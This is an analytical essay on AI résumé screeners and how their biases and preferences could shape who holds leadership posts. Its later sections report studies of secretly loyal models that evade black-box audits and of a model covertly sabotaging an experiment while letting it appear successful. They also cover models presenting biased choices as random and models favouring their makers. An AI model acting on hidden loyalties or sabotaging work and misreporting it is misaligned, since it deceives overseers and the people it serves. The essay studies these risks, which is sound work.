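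Candidates can also easily hide their attitude to AI by deleting two sentences about human oversight from their résumés. A board that a biased model helped to choose may therefore contain more sceptics than its members' résumés suggest, which would weaken the path from screening to poor decisions in the simulation by Mao and colleagues. But a regulator who has spent years publicly calling for checks on AI can't erase that record by rewriting a résumé. If models penalise public records as they do résumés, the penalty would fall mainly on the people best known for this kind of caution.

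### Gender and race

The direction of gender and racial bias depends on the model and the test. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of fictitious applications for about 6,000 real entry-level vacancies. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or white person. A further test compared men's and women's names.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, advanced applications with white names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black names, and men's applications 1.9 points more often than women's. Gao and colleagues put the racial gap at 1.6 points among the real employers that Kline and colleagues studied. Every later model either had no significant racial gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. Most later models also favoured women, and the largest gap was 5.8 points, for Claude 3 Haiku.

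Other studies find different biases. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), GPT-4o treated men and women almost equally, but the racial group it treated worst did only 77% as well as the group it treated best, which fails the four-fifths rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash had nearly the same result. Differences between the groups' résumés can affect this ratio, whereas Gao and colleagues changed only the name.

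Averages can also hide opposite effects within a group. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an audit of more than 360,000 résumés in which leading models gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women. If the two effects were the same size, a test that compared only Black and white candidates would show no gap.

A model may favour a group on one question and disadvantage it on another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models rated women as more qualified than men with the same résumé and were up to three times as likely to hire them, yet recommended paying them less. Some models offered women about 89 cents for every dollar they offered men. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that some models favoured Black and women candidates in certain occupations, such as software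 engineering. The Japanese study *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that the direction of gender bias may depend on how the user sets the task and on gendered wording in the job description.

The test by Guey and colleagues is more closely related to leadership because it included statements about managers. All ten models' answers favoured women, mainly because the models firmly rejected the statement that men tend to be more effective managers. Most models also agreed, less strongly, that women tend to be more effective. Llama 4 Maverick rejected both statements.

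However, the views a model agrees with are a poor guide to which candidates it will choose. When Guey and colleagues asked about age, nine of the ten models leaned towards hiring older workers. But post-training mostly reduced older candidates' chances when Bone and colleagues had models choose between profiles.

### Newer models and senior posts

Among newer models, some preferences are more common than others. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap on race or gender, but recent models from the Chinese developers Alibaba and Zhipu still favoured Black names by 1.0 and 1.6 points. An institution could therefore choose a model with no measurable gap on that test. All seven models that Mao and colleagues tested penalised sceptics, and the penalty was no smaller in the newer ones, so switching from one of those models to another would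 probably not remove it.

Human review may not remove this bias either. *Linguistic Triggers* describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI that favoured some races. Even when the bias was moderate, people followed the AI's recommendations up to 90% of the time. A search committee that spends weeks on 15 candidates should be less easily swayed, but it can't consider anyone the AI has already screened out.

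Few of these results come from senior posts. Pagan and colleagues included a chief financial officer, but their main results combine all ten jobs, and Gao and colleagues used only entry-level vacancies. Well-known leaders also raise a problem that invented applicants don't, because a model's training data may include information about them. The British government's Succession Select removes names before its model processes the profiles. That may work for civil servants, but a model could probably identify the former head of a large bank from the career history alone, and what it had learned about that person could then affect the ranking.

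## How a small preference can shape a whole leadership class

Most of the race and gender gaps that researchers have found in language models are a few percentage points. At one company, a gap of that size would change an appointment only now and then. Its effect on a country's leaders as a group depends largely on whether other institutions favor the same groups.

### Why separate biases cancel and shared ones do not

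Suppose 100 institutions each have some bias for or against candidates with a background in finance. One favours them by 12 percentage points, another marks them down by 7, and the average bias over all possible institutions is zero. If the biases are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the 100 leaders include about as many people from finance as they would without any bias. If every institution uses the same screener in the same way, they all share whatever bias it has, so the biases don't cancel.

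Most real cases fall between these two. Let *s* be the spread (standard deviation) of a single institution's bias, *n* the number of institutions, and *r* the correlation between any two of their biases. Then:

Spread of the average bias = *s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

Each institution's bias is the sum of a part that all the institutions share and a part of its own. The shared part accounts for a fraction *r* of the variance (the square of the spread). Averaging over *n* institutions divides the variance of the separate parts by *n* but leaves the variance of the shared part unchanged.

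| Correlation between institutions (illustration: *s* = 10 points, *n* = 100) | Spread of the average bias | Chance that the average is more than 5 points from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 point | Less than one in a million |
| 0.1 | 3.3 points | 13% |
| 0.3 | 5.5 points | 37% |
| 1 | 10 points | 62% |

The last column assumes that biases follow a bell curve. The expected bias is zero in every row, but the higher the correlation, the more likely the whole leadership class is to lean noticeably one way. Adding more institutions would hardly reduce that risk, because at a correlation of 0.3 the spread stays at about 5.5 points however many there are.

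These inputs are invented, though researchers have measured something like *s* for human employers. In an experiment with 108 large American companies, Kline and colleagues found that the racial gap in contact rates had a spread of 1.9 percentage points between companies, and the gender gap 2.7 points. The gender gap matches the illustration more closely, because some companies favoured men, others favoured women, and the average gap was not significant. If the companies' gender biases were independent, the spread of their average would be about 0.26 points. If all 108 switched to one screener whose bias was drawn from the same distribution, the spread would be 2.7 points, ten times as large. That is well below the 10 points in the table, but employers contacted only about 24% of applicants, so a gap of 2.7 points changes someone's chances by roughly a ninth.

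Human biases are also correlated across companies. Industry explained about half of the variation between companies in both gaps, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.5 between two companies in the same industry. Someone who spends their career in one industry already faces related biases at each employer.

Nobody has measured *r* for AI screeners in leadership searches. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.65 between models from different developers, but it concerns mistakes about individual applicants rather than a lean towards a group. There is better evidence on whether models lean in the same direction. All ten models that Guey and colleagues tested leaned the same way on all six of their workplace topics, including remote work and the four-day week. If each model's direction were a coin toss, all ten would agree on a given topic about once in 500 tries. *Robustly Improving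 LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found little bias in leading models when the prompt was simple. When it added a realistic description of the employer, the models favoured Black and female applicants, even for companies as different as Meta and Palantir. So two institutions that give different models different instructions may still have biases in the same direction.

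Sharing a screener is not always worse than separate human judgement, because the formula covers only bias that varies between employers, not bias that nearly all of them share. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), an experiment with fictitious résumés, found that Black men applying for management jobs were 28% less likely than white men to hear back. The gap was 5.1 percentage points, about three times the gap in office support jobs. A shared screener without that bias would be an improvement.

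When many institutions share one screener, an applicant's chances at all of them depend on a single result. In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) graded 97 of the companies in their experiment. The gap between white and Black applicants averaged 24% at companies with the worst grade and 3% at those with the best. Applicants can currently avoid the worst companies by applying to others. Their earlier work also found smaller gaps at companies that seemed to have centralised their recruiting, so central control may reduce bias when somebody oversees it. However, that evidence concerns departments within a company, not a tool shared by rival companies.

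### Small advantages over a career

A preference can also build up over time. Suppose two equally able groups start at the same size, and at each of five stages, members of one group are 1.2 times as likely to be promoted. Each stage multiplies the ratio between the groups by 1.2, so after five it is 1.2⁵, or about 2.5 to 1.

| Promotions so far (illustration) | Favoured group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
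| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 63% | 37% |
| 5 | 71% | 29% |

The factor of 1.2 is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for an AI screener across a series of promotions. It is close to some gaps in the first stage of hiring by humans. The results for management jobs in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* imply that white men were about 1.2 times as likely to hear back as white women, and about 1.4 times as likely as Black men.

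The effect also depends on whether the promotions all favour the same group. Suppose each of the five favours one group by a factor of 1.2, and a separate coin toss decides which group. All five will favour the same group only one time in 16. Most often, three will favour one group and two the other, which leaves a split of 55 to 45, and people who pass through other employers may face the opposite preference. If the same unchanging screener is used at every step, the split is always 71 to 29.

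However, screeners' biases can change. Among the OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues tested, the gap favoured white names by 2.1 points in 2023 and Black names by 0.6 points in 2024, with no significant gap in 2026. Over a 30-year career, a bias that changed direction this often would partly cancel out. Preferences that persist from one generation of models to the next are the most likely to build up.

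*Insidious Nonetheless* (Du, Nordell and Joseph, 2021) simulates promotion in a single eight-level company where men and women succeed at projects equally often. Women got slightly less credit for success and slightly more blame for failure, among other biases. The average difference was only about 3%, but men still came to dominate the upper levels. Small, frequent biases did the most damage. Unequal access to special projects, which counted three times as much as ordinary ones, affected the very top but happened too rarely to change every level.

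The women who reached the top of the simulated company had better records than the men there, because they had needed more successes to be promoted. If the people deciding later promotions gave these records full credit, the advantage would shrink towards the top, and multiplying by 1.2 each time would overstate it.

Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, reproduced the older simulation that Du and colleagues built on. They found that its large gap takes decades of promotions to appear and requires a constant bias, with people leaving at random at a low, steady rate. The gap was smaller when departures were more closely tied to performance. Senior executives often leave because of their results, so the table above is probably closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

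### Whether people correct the screener

This would matter little if the people who read a screener's suggestions corrected its mistakes. The best-known test of whether they do is *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Washington. In the study, 528 people recruited online chose candidates for 16 occupations, half of them well paid, such as construction manager and health services manager. Each time, they had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, so anyone who avoided that candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other.

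The researchers simulated the AI advice. They set its moderate bias by running résumés through three real language models, and made its severe bias as extreme as possible.

| Advice on the well-paid jobs | AI favoured white candidates | People chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
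| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People who showed no preference of their own adopted the AI's almost exactly, whichever way it leaned. The 90% figure is for severe bias, although *Linguistic Triggers* reports it for moderate bias.

They resisted in a few situations, mostly only in part:

- **Extreme bias.** When the AI always favoured one side, people's choices were 9 to 15 points less one-sided than its advice.
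- **Low regard for the advice, when the bias was a familiar one.** People who called the recommendations unimportant shifted by only 4 points when a severe bias matched common stereotypes. When it ran against those stereotypes, they shifted by 49 points.
- **A prior test of their own associations.** Taking an implicit association test beforehand, which measures how quickly someone links race with status, raised the choice of candidates who did not fit the stereotype by about 13%. The individual comparisons behind this figure were not statistically significant.

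Neither hiring experience nor knowledge of AI's use in hiring made a clear difference. In a summary quoted by HR Dive, Wilson said that people went along with the bias unless it was obvious.

The experiment probably exaggerates how far a search committee would defer. The four good candidates were nearly equal, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a noticeably worse one, and they had little time and no stake in the result. But near-equal candidates are common on executive longlists, so using them in the experiment is more realistic for leadership roles than for most jobs.

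Professional recruiters did better in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), which followed 58,765 searches at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For every search, software offered a list of 100 candidates, and recruiters could use it or go straight to searching the database themselves. The study measured the ratio of women's chances of being on the contact list to men's, so 1 would mean equal chances.

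| Who chose the candidates | Women's chances relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The software's top picks alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list, then searched themselves | 0.85 |
| – those they took from the list | 0.79 |
| – those they found afterwards | 0.88 |

So recruiters partly corrected the software's list, and found a more balanced group when they looked beyond it. They chose when to use the list, so differences between the searches may explain some of the result. For executive and board posts, women were 1.39 times as likely as men to hear from a recruiter, although they made up only about a quarter of the people in that category. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may be making up for a gap they know about.

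That explanation would also limit how widely the good news applies. Recruiters know that boards have too few women and can look for more. Hardly anyone checks whether a longlist has too few people who are wary of AI or have had an unusual career. The Danish recruiters could also search a whole database, while Wilson's participants could not. A board that receives six names from a search firm is closer to Wilson's participants, even if it spends weeks considering them.

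Effort and attitude also affect how much people defer to AI outside hiring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when correcting them took extra work, or when they held favourable views of AI. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). AI explanations can increase over-reliance, unless checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone.

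Deferring to an AI screener is sometimes sensible. In *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen with the help of AI interview reports passed their final interviews about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. The reports improved predictions less than half as much for more experienced candidates as for junior ones, presumably because an experienced person's résumé already contains much of the useful information. The case for trusting a screener's opinion is therefore probably weaker for senior posts.

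### How chosen leaders shape the next choice

Leaders decide which tools their organisations buy. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters and found that many had taken up AI because their superiors wanted them to. One said their company had set every department a goal of using AI to be more productive in the coming year. The recruiters reported only marginal gains in efficiency.

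Mao and colleagues found that screeners tend to mark down candidates who want people to check AI's work. If that affects who becomes a leader, later leaders may be more willing to buy more AI and, based on the evidence about attitudes above, slower to correct it. There is some evidence for each step, but nobody has observed the whole process. When candidates' qualifications differed, the penalty rarely decided the comparison, so its effect on any one appointment would be small.

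Leaders' careers also become examples of what to look for in future leaders. The pymetrics models that Bommasani and colleagues studied, for instance, learned from each client's current employees. A company can do the same with a language model without training it. A recruitment director told Surati and colleagues that AI looks for patterns in the people the company has been talking to and creates an ideal profile, which the company can use to write the job description and plan the interviews.

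This loop can preserve an imbalance or make it grow, depending on how the screener uses what it has learned. Suppose 60 of 100 leaders come from finance, although only half of the equally able candidates do. If the screener recommends finance people 60% of the time, the imbalance stays the same. But screeners usually rank people, and institutions take those at the top. If a finance background adds even a small bonus to a candidate's score, and the candidates are otherwise equal, every new appointment goes to someone from finance. If a random tenth of the posts changed hands each year, the number of leaders from other fields would fall from 40 to about 14 after ten years. Real candidates are seldom exactly equal, so the change would be slower.

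Data on how appointees later performed could break the loop. Erel and colleagues trained an algorithm on such data for directors, but few boards have made enough appointments to do the same.

### Who gains influence

Several parties affect who reaches a shortlist, mostly without intending to favour anyone.

| Party | What it controls | How far its influence extends |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the foundation model | What the model associates with a good leader, and when a new version replaces it | Every product built on the model, including those of rival firms |
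| Vendor of the screening tool | Which profiles the tool searches, how it scores them and where it draws the line | All the vendor's clients |
| Search firm | Whom consultants contact, and how they describe each person to the board | The firm's clients |
| Whoever writes the criteria | Who counts as eligible at all | Usually one post |

The developer has the widest reach but the least control over any single appointment. The person who writes the criteria for one post has the most control over who fills it, and can exclude hundreds of people with a line about industry experience. When that person asks a chatbot to draft the line, some of this control passes to the developer.

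The people who make the final choice may not notice how much AI has influenced it. Almost all the recruiters who spoke to Surati and colleagues felt that they made the decisions, yet AI had often written the job description, the interview questions and the scoring guide, and then summarised the interviews. One recruiter said people very rarely went back to the interview transcripts. Another moved candidates forward "almost blindly" once a bot had approved them, but still felt in control because the bot followed instructions. The study cannot show how common this is, because it covered 22 volunteers who all used AI, but it does show how someone can sincerely claim to have the final say when software has largely framed the choice.

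A developer has less influence when institutions want different things, provided that people who know the post write the criteria. In the first illustration, cutting the correlation from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the spread of the average bias from 5.5 points to 3.3. Independent nominations reduce the developer's influence more directly. If directors, staff or outside bodies proposed half of all appointees without the screener, and those proposals had no common bias, a 10-point lean in the screener would become a 5-point lean across the whole class. But directors' own networks are biased too, and relying on them would bring back the closed selection that AI might otherwise open up.

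Interviewing finalists is a good way to check whether a particular person can do the job, but a much weaker way to check the shortlist itself. If 70% of the finalists share a trait that the screener favours, a panel with no bias will still appoint someone with that trait about 70% of the time. To change that, the panel has to ask who else was available.

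## How a model's preferences could steer who holds power

A preference in a widely used screening model becomes a political matter if the people it favours go on to run governments, armies or large companies. Such a preference could arise in three ways. It may be unintended and go unnoticed. A developer, government or insider may make the model favour their allies. Or the model may have aims of its own and favour people who are likely to give AI more authority.

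The research discussed below includes no case of a model steering a real appointment in any of these ways. Laboratory evidence supports some of the steps, but only argument supports the others.

### Replacing officials and choosing them

Most of the ideas come from two works published in 2025. Both are mainly about AI taking over officials' work, with little about AI choosing who becomes an official.

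Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. They note that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to carry out policies, and any of these people may refuse or tell a journalist. A leader who could replace them with AI systems loyal only to the leader would no longer depend on their cooperation. Davidson and colleagues also warn of AI that appears to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else, and of a few people gaining access to far stronger AI than everyone else has. They say all of this requires much more capable AI than existed when they wrote, in April 2025.

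Their account deals with appointments only indirectly. They note that anyone planning a coup today has to work out who would support it, and they worry about leaders putting loyal AI into bodies that are supposed to check the government, such as electoral commissions. A screening model could produce a weaker version of the same result with human staff by favouring candidates who would go along with the leader, though this is an inference from their argument. Human appointees would be less dependable than loyal software because they can change their minds once in office.

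A model's preferences might change who holds power even if they affected only a few military appointments, because coups have succeeded with very small forces. Davidson and colleagues give the example of Dahomey, now Benin, where 60 troops deposed the head of state in 1967. The US Army's algorithm for battalion command already affects appointments at this level, though nothing suggests that candidates' politics influence its results.

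Davidson and colleagues come closest to describing a shared screener in a scenario where most officers take advice from the same AI system because it is the best available. The plotters hack the system and use it to tell every officer at once that the coup has broad support. The danger comes from so many officers relying on one system, although it advises them rather than selecting them.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose influence over their institutions without anyone planning it. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has to keep them fairly content. As AI takes over their work, the government depends on them less and they lose influence over it, even if each AI system does exactly what its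 users ask. Competition keeps this going because organisations that insist on human control tend to lose to those that don't. Elections might continue while politicians rely increasingly on AI for advice on which laws to pass and what existing laws mean.

Hiring appears only once in their argument, in a list of business decisions that companies may hand to AI. The argument could extend to choosing leaders. A board under pressure to cut costs may prefer a chief executive who will automate quickly, and a screener that marks down people wary of AI would also favour such candidates. But if competition and the screener favour the same people, it will be hard to tell how much difference the screener made.

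### A preference that nobody intended

An unintended preference would change who holds power only if all of the following were true:

1. The model consistently prefers some kinds of people or outcomes.
2. The preference still matters when the model reads a full career history and people make the final choice.
3. Many institutions use the model, or other models with the same preference.
4. Nobody notices the preference and corrects it.
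5. The people who get the posts use them differently from the people who would otherwise have had them.

There is good evidence that models have fairly consistent preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) measured how they trade one outcome against another, such as lives in different countries or the well-being of particular individuals. For each kind of outcome, the researchers fitted a curve to the model's choices:

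Value of *N* units = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

They then calculated how many units of one thing the model valued as much as a given number of another. If two countries both had an *a* of 1 and their values of *b* differed by 0.7, one life in the country with the higher *b* would count for about as much as two in the other. GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. These were answers to survey questions, so they do not show that GPT-4o would prefer a Pakistani candidate for a job.

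*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that a model told which assistant it was, sometimes falsely, preferred the company behind that assistant. It also became more positive about that company's chief executive, but fame seemed to matter too. Models were most positive about Google's Sundar Pichai, followed by OpenAI's Sam Altman and then Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who was less widely known. If models generally favour famous people, a screener that recognises candidates would help those who have already held prominent posts.

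It is less clear that such preferences would affect a real search. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports one test that resembles screening, in which AI coding agents graded two sets of written answers labelled with the model that had supposedly produced each one. In fact, the same model had written them all. Every agent gave higher marks to answers labelled as a more capable model's. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, also gave higher marks to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o, while OpenAI's agent, Codex, favoured the GPT-4o label on one of the two sets.

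The names of universities and former employers on a CV are similar labels, although they carry some real information. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias from Claude Code but not from Codex. Betley and colleagues say many of the biases they found were small.

A small bias could still decide a close contest. In another of their tests, a user who could not choose between two leisure activities asked the model to pick one at random. Several models tended to pick the activities they had said they preferred in a separate conversation. They did so even when they had access to a clock they could have used to choose randomly, and they mostly presented the result as random. A committee that can't decide between two finalists should toss a coin itself rather than ask a model to pick one at random.

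A model's explanation may not reveal its preference. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate how many spots there are on all the world's living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a certain number. Claude models often revised their estimates until they favored the good cause, while repeating that they were answering honestly. Qwen and Gemini models were more open about what they were doing. A screening model's reasons for preferring a candidate could be just as misleading, even if every fact in them is correct.

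When many institutions use the same model to screen candidates, its preferences do not average out across them. But preferences differ between models. In tests by Betley and colleagues, Claude was more optimistic about the AI market when a user was considering investing in Anthropic than when the user was considering OpenAI. GPT models did not favor OpenAI in this way, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

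The last condition has the least support. Someone from finance may run a ministry much as a lawyer would. A model's preference for finance would then be unfair to lawyers but would hardly change how the country is governed. A preference for a trait that affects how people use power, such as deference to superiors, would matter more.

### Why a slight preference is hard to detect

Suppose half of the suitable candidates for a set of posts have some trait, and a screener raises their share of appointments from 50% to 55%. In ten appointments, people with the trait will get seven or more posts about 27% of the time. But a fair process would also produce that result 17% of the time, so it would be only weak evidence of bias.

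The number of appointments needed to detect the lean is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ is the fair share and *p*₁ is the share with the screener. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real lean. At the early 2026 rate, S&P 500 companies appoint about 90 chief executives a year. The last column shows how long an investigator would have to wait if one screener had influenced all those appointments.

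| Share of posts with the screener (fair share 50%) | Appointments needed | Time at 90 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 | 54 years |
| 55% | about 780 | 9 years |
| 60% | about 190 | 2 years |
| 70% | about 47 | 6 months |

If only a fifth of the companies used the screener, detecting the five-point lean would take more than 40 years. The developer would replace the model many times before then.

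Detecting a bias is even harder in practice, because nobody knows what the fair share is. An investigator who compared appointments made with and without the screener would need about 1,560 of each. The investigator would also have to guess which trait the screener favors. Checking 100 traits would produce about five false alarms, and guarding against those would raise the 780 in the table to about 1,860.

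A preference this hard to detect also has a limited effect. A shift from 50% to 55% would change four or five of 90 appointments a year. The worrying cases are powerful posts that are rarely filled. A country may appoint a central bank governor only once in several years, so statistics on past appointments will never show whether a model changed the choice.

Testing the model directly avoids the shortage of appointments to study, because a tester can invent as many candidates as the test requires. The tester still has to know what to look for, which is easier when someone has an obvious interest in the result.

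### A model that someone has made loyal

A model has a *secret loyalty* if someone has deliberately made it serve their interests without telling the people who use or check it. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call this party the *principal*, which could be a foreign state or an executive at an AI company, for example. *AI Integrity* (2026) compares the parties who might tamper with a model. States have the most money and skill, while insiders already have access but risk prosecution. Davidson and colleagues consider the leaders of AI companies the greatest risk.

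| What must be true | Evidence for it | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The principal gains more by tampering than by backing allies openly | None found | Leaders can appoint many allies legally |
| The model can recognise allies and favour them without behaving oddly elsewhere | Researchers have built models with narrow loyalties | A candidate's file may not show whose ally they are |
| The loyalty escapes checks | Auditors who could only question such models did badly | Auditors with more access do better, and rival models may disagree |
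| The allies win the posts | People often follow moderately biased advice | Interviews and background checks may expose weak candidates or suspicious ties |

An actor has more reason to tamper with a screening model when it does not control the institution using it. A president who wants loyal generals usually has legal ways to promote them, and whoever writes the criteria for a search can exclude rivals without touching the model. But a foreign government might care who becomes defence minister in a neighbouring country, and an AI developer has an interest in who runs the competition authority that could investigate it.

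The closest real cases involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In 2025, xAI's head of engineering, Igor Babuschkin, said that someone had changed Grok's instructions to make it refuse queries that brought up sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, according to Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*. In July of that year, Grok 4 sometimes consulted Musk's stated views before answering political questions. Kwon and colleagues describe this in their summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, and report that xAI called the behaviour unintended. Neither case concerned appointments, and both involved a public chatbot. Far fewer people would see the results of a screener that a search firm used privately.

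Finke and Casper also tested whether models favour the companies that made them. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 forms of question. They registered their plan in advance, then scored how favourable the answers were. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own company's controversies more favourably than other models did. The researchers found no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta or Google. For xAI, the partiality score was 0.15, on a scale where 1 would mean that a model was always entirely favourable to its own company and entirely unfavourable to the others.

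Nobody outside the companies knows whether they intended this, whether it is a by-product of other training choices, or whether the models developed it without anyone's guidance. If the companies intended it, it would be close to a secret loyalty. Otherwise, it would be an unintended preference like those described earlier. An ordinary user would not notice it, since it appears only in comparisons across many answers. The study did not ask models to assess people, but a model that plays down its maker's scandals might also rate a candidate lower for having investigated them. Testers could check this by giving the model the same CV with and without the investigation.

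*Alignment audits* look for objectives that a model's developer has not disclosed, and their record so far is mixed. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger trained models to favour a particular principal in certain situations. Auditors limited to questioning the models could not reliably tell them from unaltered ones. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for.

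Auditors do better when they can see how the developer trained the model. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment by Marks and others in which teams with access to the training data found a hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. But unwanted traits can also survive checks on training data.

*AuditBench* (2026) is a broader test, in which an AI investigator tried to find hidden behaviours, some subtle and some obvious, that researchers had planted in 56 models. Its success varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. It did best with tools that wrote many different questions for the model. Several tools that worked well by themselves helped the investigator less than expected.

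A search firm would struggle to run such an audit. It usually rents a model through a software vendor, so it can query the model but cannot see the training data. It would have to rely on the developer, who may be the party it suspects.

Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, is more hopeful about detection because there are few plausible principals, meaning people a model might be secretly loyal to. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority principals, mainly senior officials and AI executives, and between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes technical staff with access to training. Auditors could test a model's loyalty to each in turn.

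That advantage shrinks when the model chooses people. The principal's name may not appear in a candidate's file, so the auditor would need to know who the principal's allies are, and there could be thousands. The model would also have to identify them. If it relied on a crude sign, such as past employment at the principal's company, it would miss many allies and favour some enemies, and an auditor could test for that sign quite easily.

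### A model with aims of its own

In the third scenario, the model picks up an aim during training, such as spreading the use of AI, without anyone tampering with it. It then favours candidates who would further that aim. This requires more than a preference, because the model has to treat the appointment as a means to an end. It would also have to judge correctly which candidates would give AI more authority, and those candidates would have to follow through once in office.

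Mao and colleagues found that screeners mark down people who want humans to check AI, and that simulated boards that trusted AI were ready to hand decisions to it. Both findings would fit this scenario. But the models were probably trained on a great deal of business writing that treats AI as modern and checking as a delay, and they may simply repeat that attitude.

Comparing different posts could distinguish these explanations. A habit picked up from business writing should affect most jobs similarly, while a model with a plan would give far more weight to a defence minister's view of AI than to a cook's. Mao and colleagues tested only ordinary occupations, so their results cannot settle the question. Until someone runs the comparison, habit is the more likely explanation because it requires fewer assumptions.

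Some evidence suggests that models will act on their own objections and hide it. Anthropic describes a case in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an AI experiment, secretly spoiled it and let the run appear successful. The model admitted this only when researchers asked directly. Several other models also interfered without permission, but they disclosed what they had done. These models were working on AI research, and objecting to an experiment is much simpler than planning the make-up of a government.

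A screener could help someone without falsifying a score. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. A model that researched 15 executives might likewise search a little harder for the achievements of those it preferred. Every statement in the resulting profiles could be true, and a reader could not see what the model had not looked for.

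Coordination may not be much of an obstacle, because copies of one model working for different search firms would share an aim and could make similar choices without communicating. Time is a bigger problem. A minister appointed this year might not expand AI's role for several years, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model. To have a reason to favor that minister, the model would have to care about what happens after its replacement, or about AI in general.

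Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence without any deliberate scheme by AI, because companies and states already have reasons to delegate more to AI. If they are right, a growing number of leaders who are keen on AI would be weak evidence that the models have aims, since boards and voters might be choosing such leaders for their own reasons.

### What stands in the way

Comparing models from rival developers is a good defence against a secret loyalty. Banerjee points out that if one company's model is loyal to someone, the others probably aren't, since a single principal would have to corrupt them all. An institution could put the same longlist through three models and investigate if one of them kept favouring the same circle of people. It would need to look for a pattern, because even models without a secret loyalty will often disagree about candidates who are close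 in merit.

This works much less well against a preference that models from different developers share, such as the one against sceptics of AI. Banerjee also thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull well ahead of the rest, leaving no equally capable model to check its own. That may matter less for reading CVs than for other tasks, since a somewhat weaker model could still do the comparison.

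Any screener's influence is limited because people interview the finalists. Interviewers can reject an obvious crony, although an able ally may well pass. Boards also know their own senior staff, so a model is unlikely to stop directors from considering a finance chief they meet every month. The screener can influence the choice more when the people choosing don't know the candidates.

Elections, journalists and courts provide further checks, mostly after the appointment. No screener decides who wins a presidential vote, and voters can dismiss a government whose appointees do badly. Reporters can trace connections between officials, and would probably notice if three regulators in a row had worked for the same AI company. Courts can order an institution to hand over its records, but only if someone brings a case, and a person who never knew about the search is unlikely to bring one. All these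 checks work better against favouritism towards a recognisable group than against a slight lean towards a certain temperament or career.

Developers also have rules for their models' behaviour. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which Finke and Casper quote, says the company does not want Claude to privilege Anthropic's interests in deciding how to help users. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its assistant from steering users towards an agenda of its own, including by leaving out relevant facts. Yet models from both companies treated their makers more leniently in the tests, so the developers have not fully achieved what these rules describe.

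Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to go further and adopt rules that AI must not help with coups and that government AI must not serve partisan interests. A rule against coups would rarely apply to a shortlist, because each appointment on its own is legal and looks normal. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that some misuse closely resembles lawful activity and becomes apparent only over many uses of a model, so they recommend that developers keep records and review them for patterns.

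People may also push back before much harm is done. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only the feedback that makes the process worse and leaving out opposition and conflict. Jedlička stresses that people act on what they believe is happening, whether or not they are right. If voters came to believe that a chatbot had picked the cabinet, the government might have to drop the tool even if its advice had been fair.

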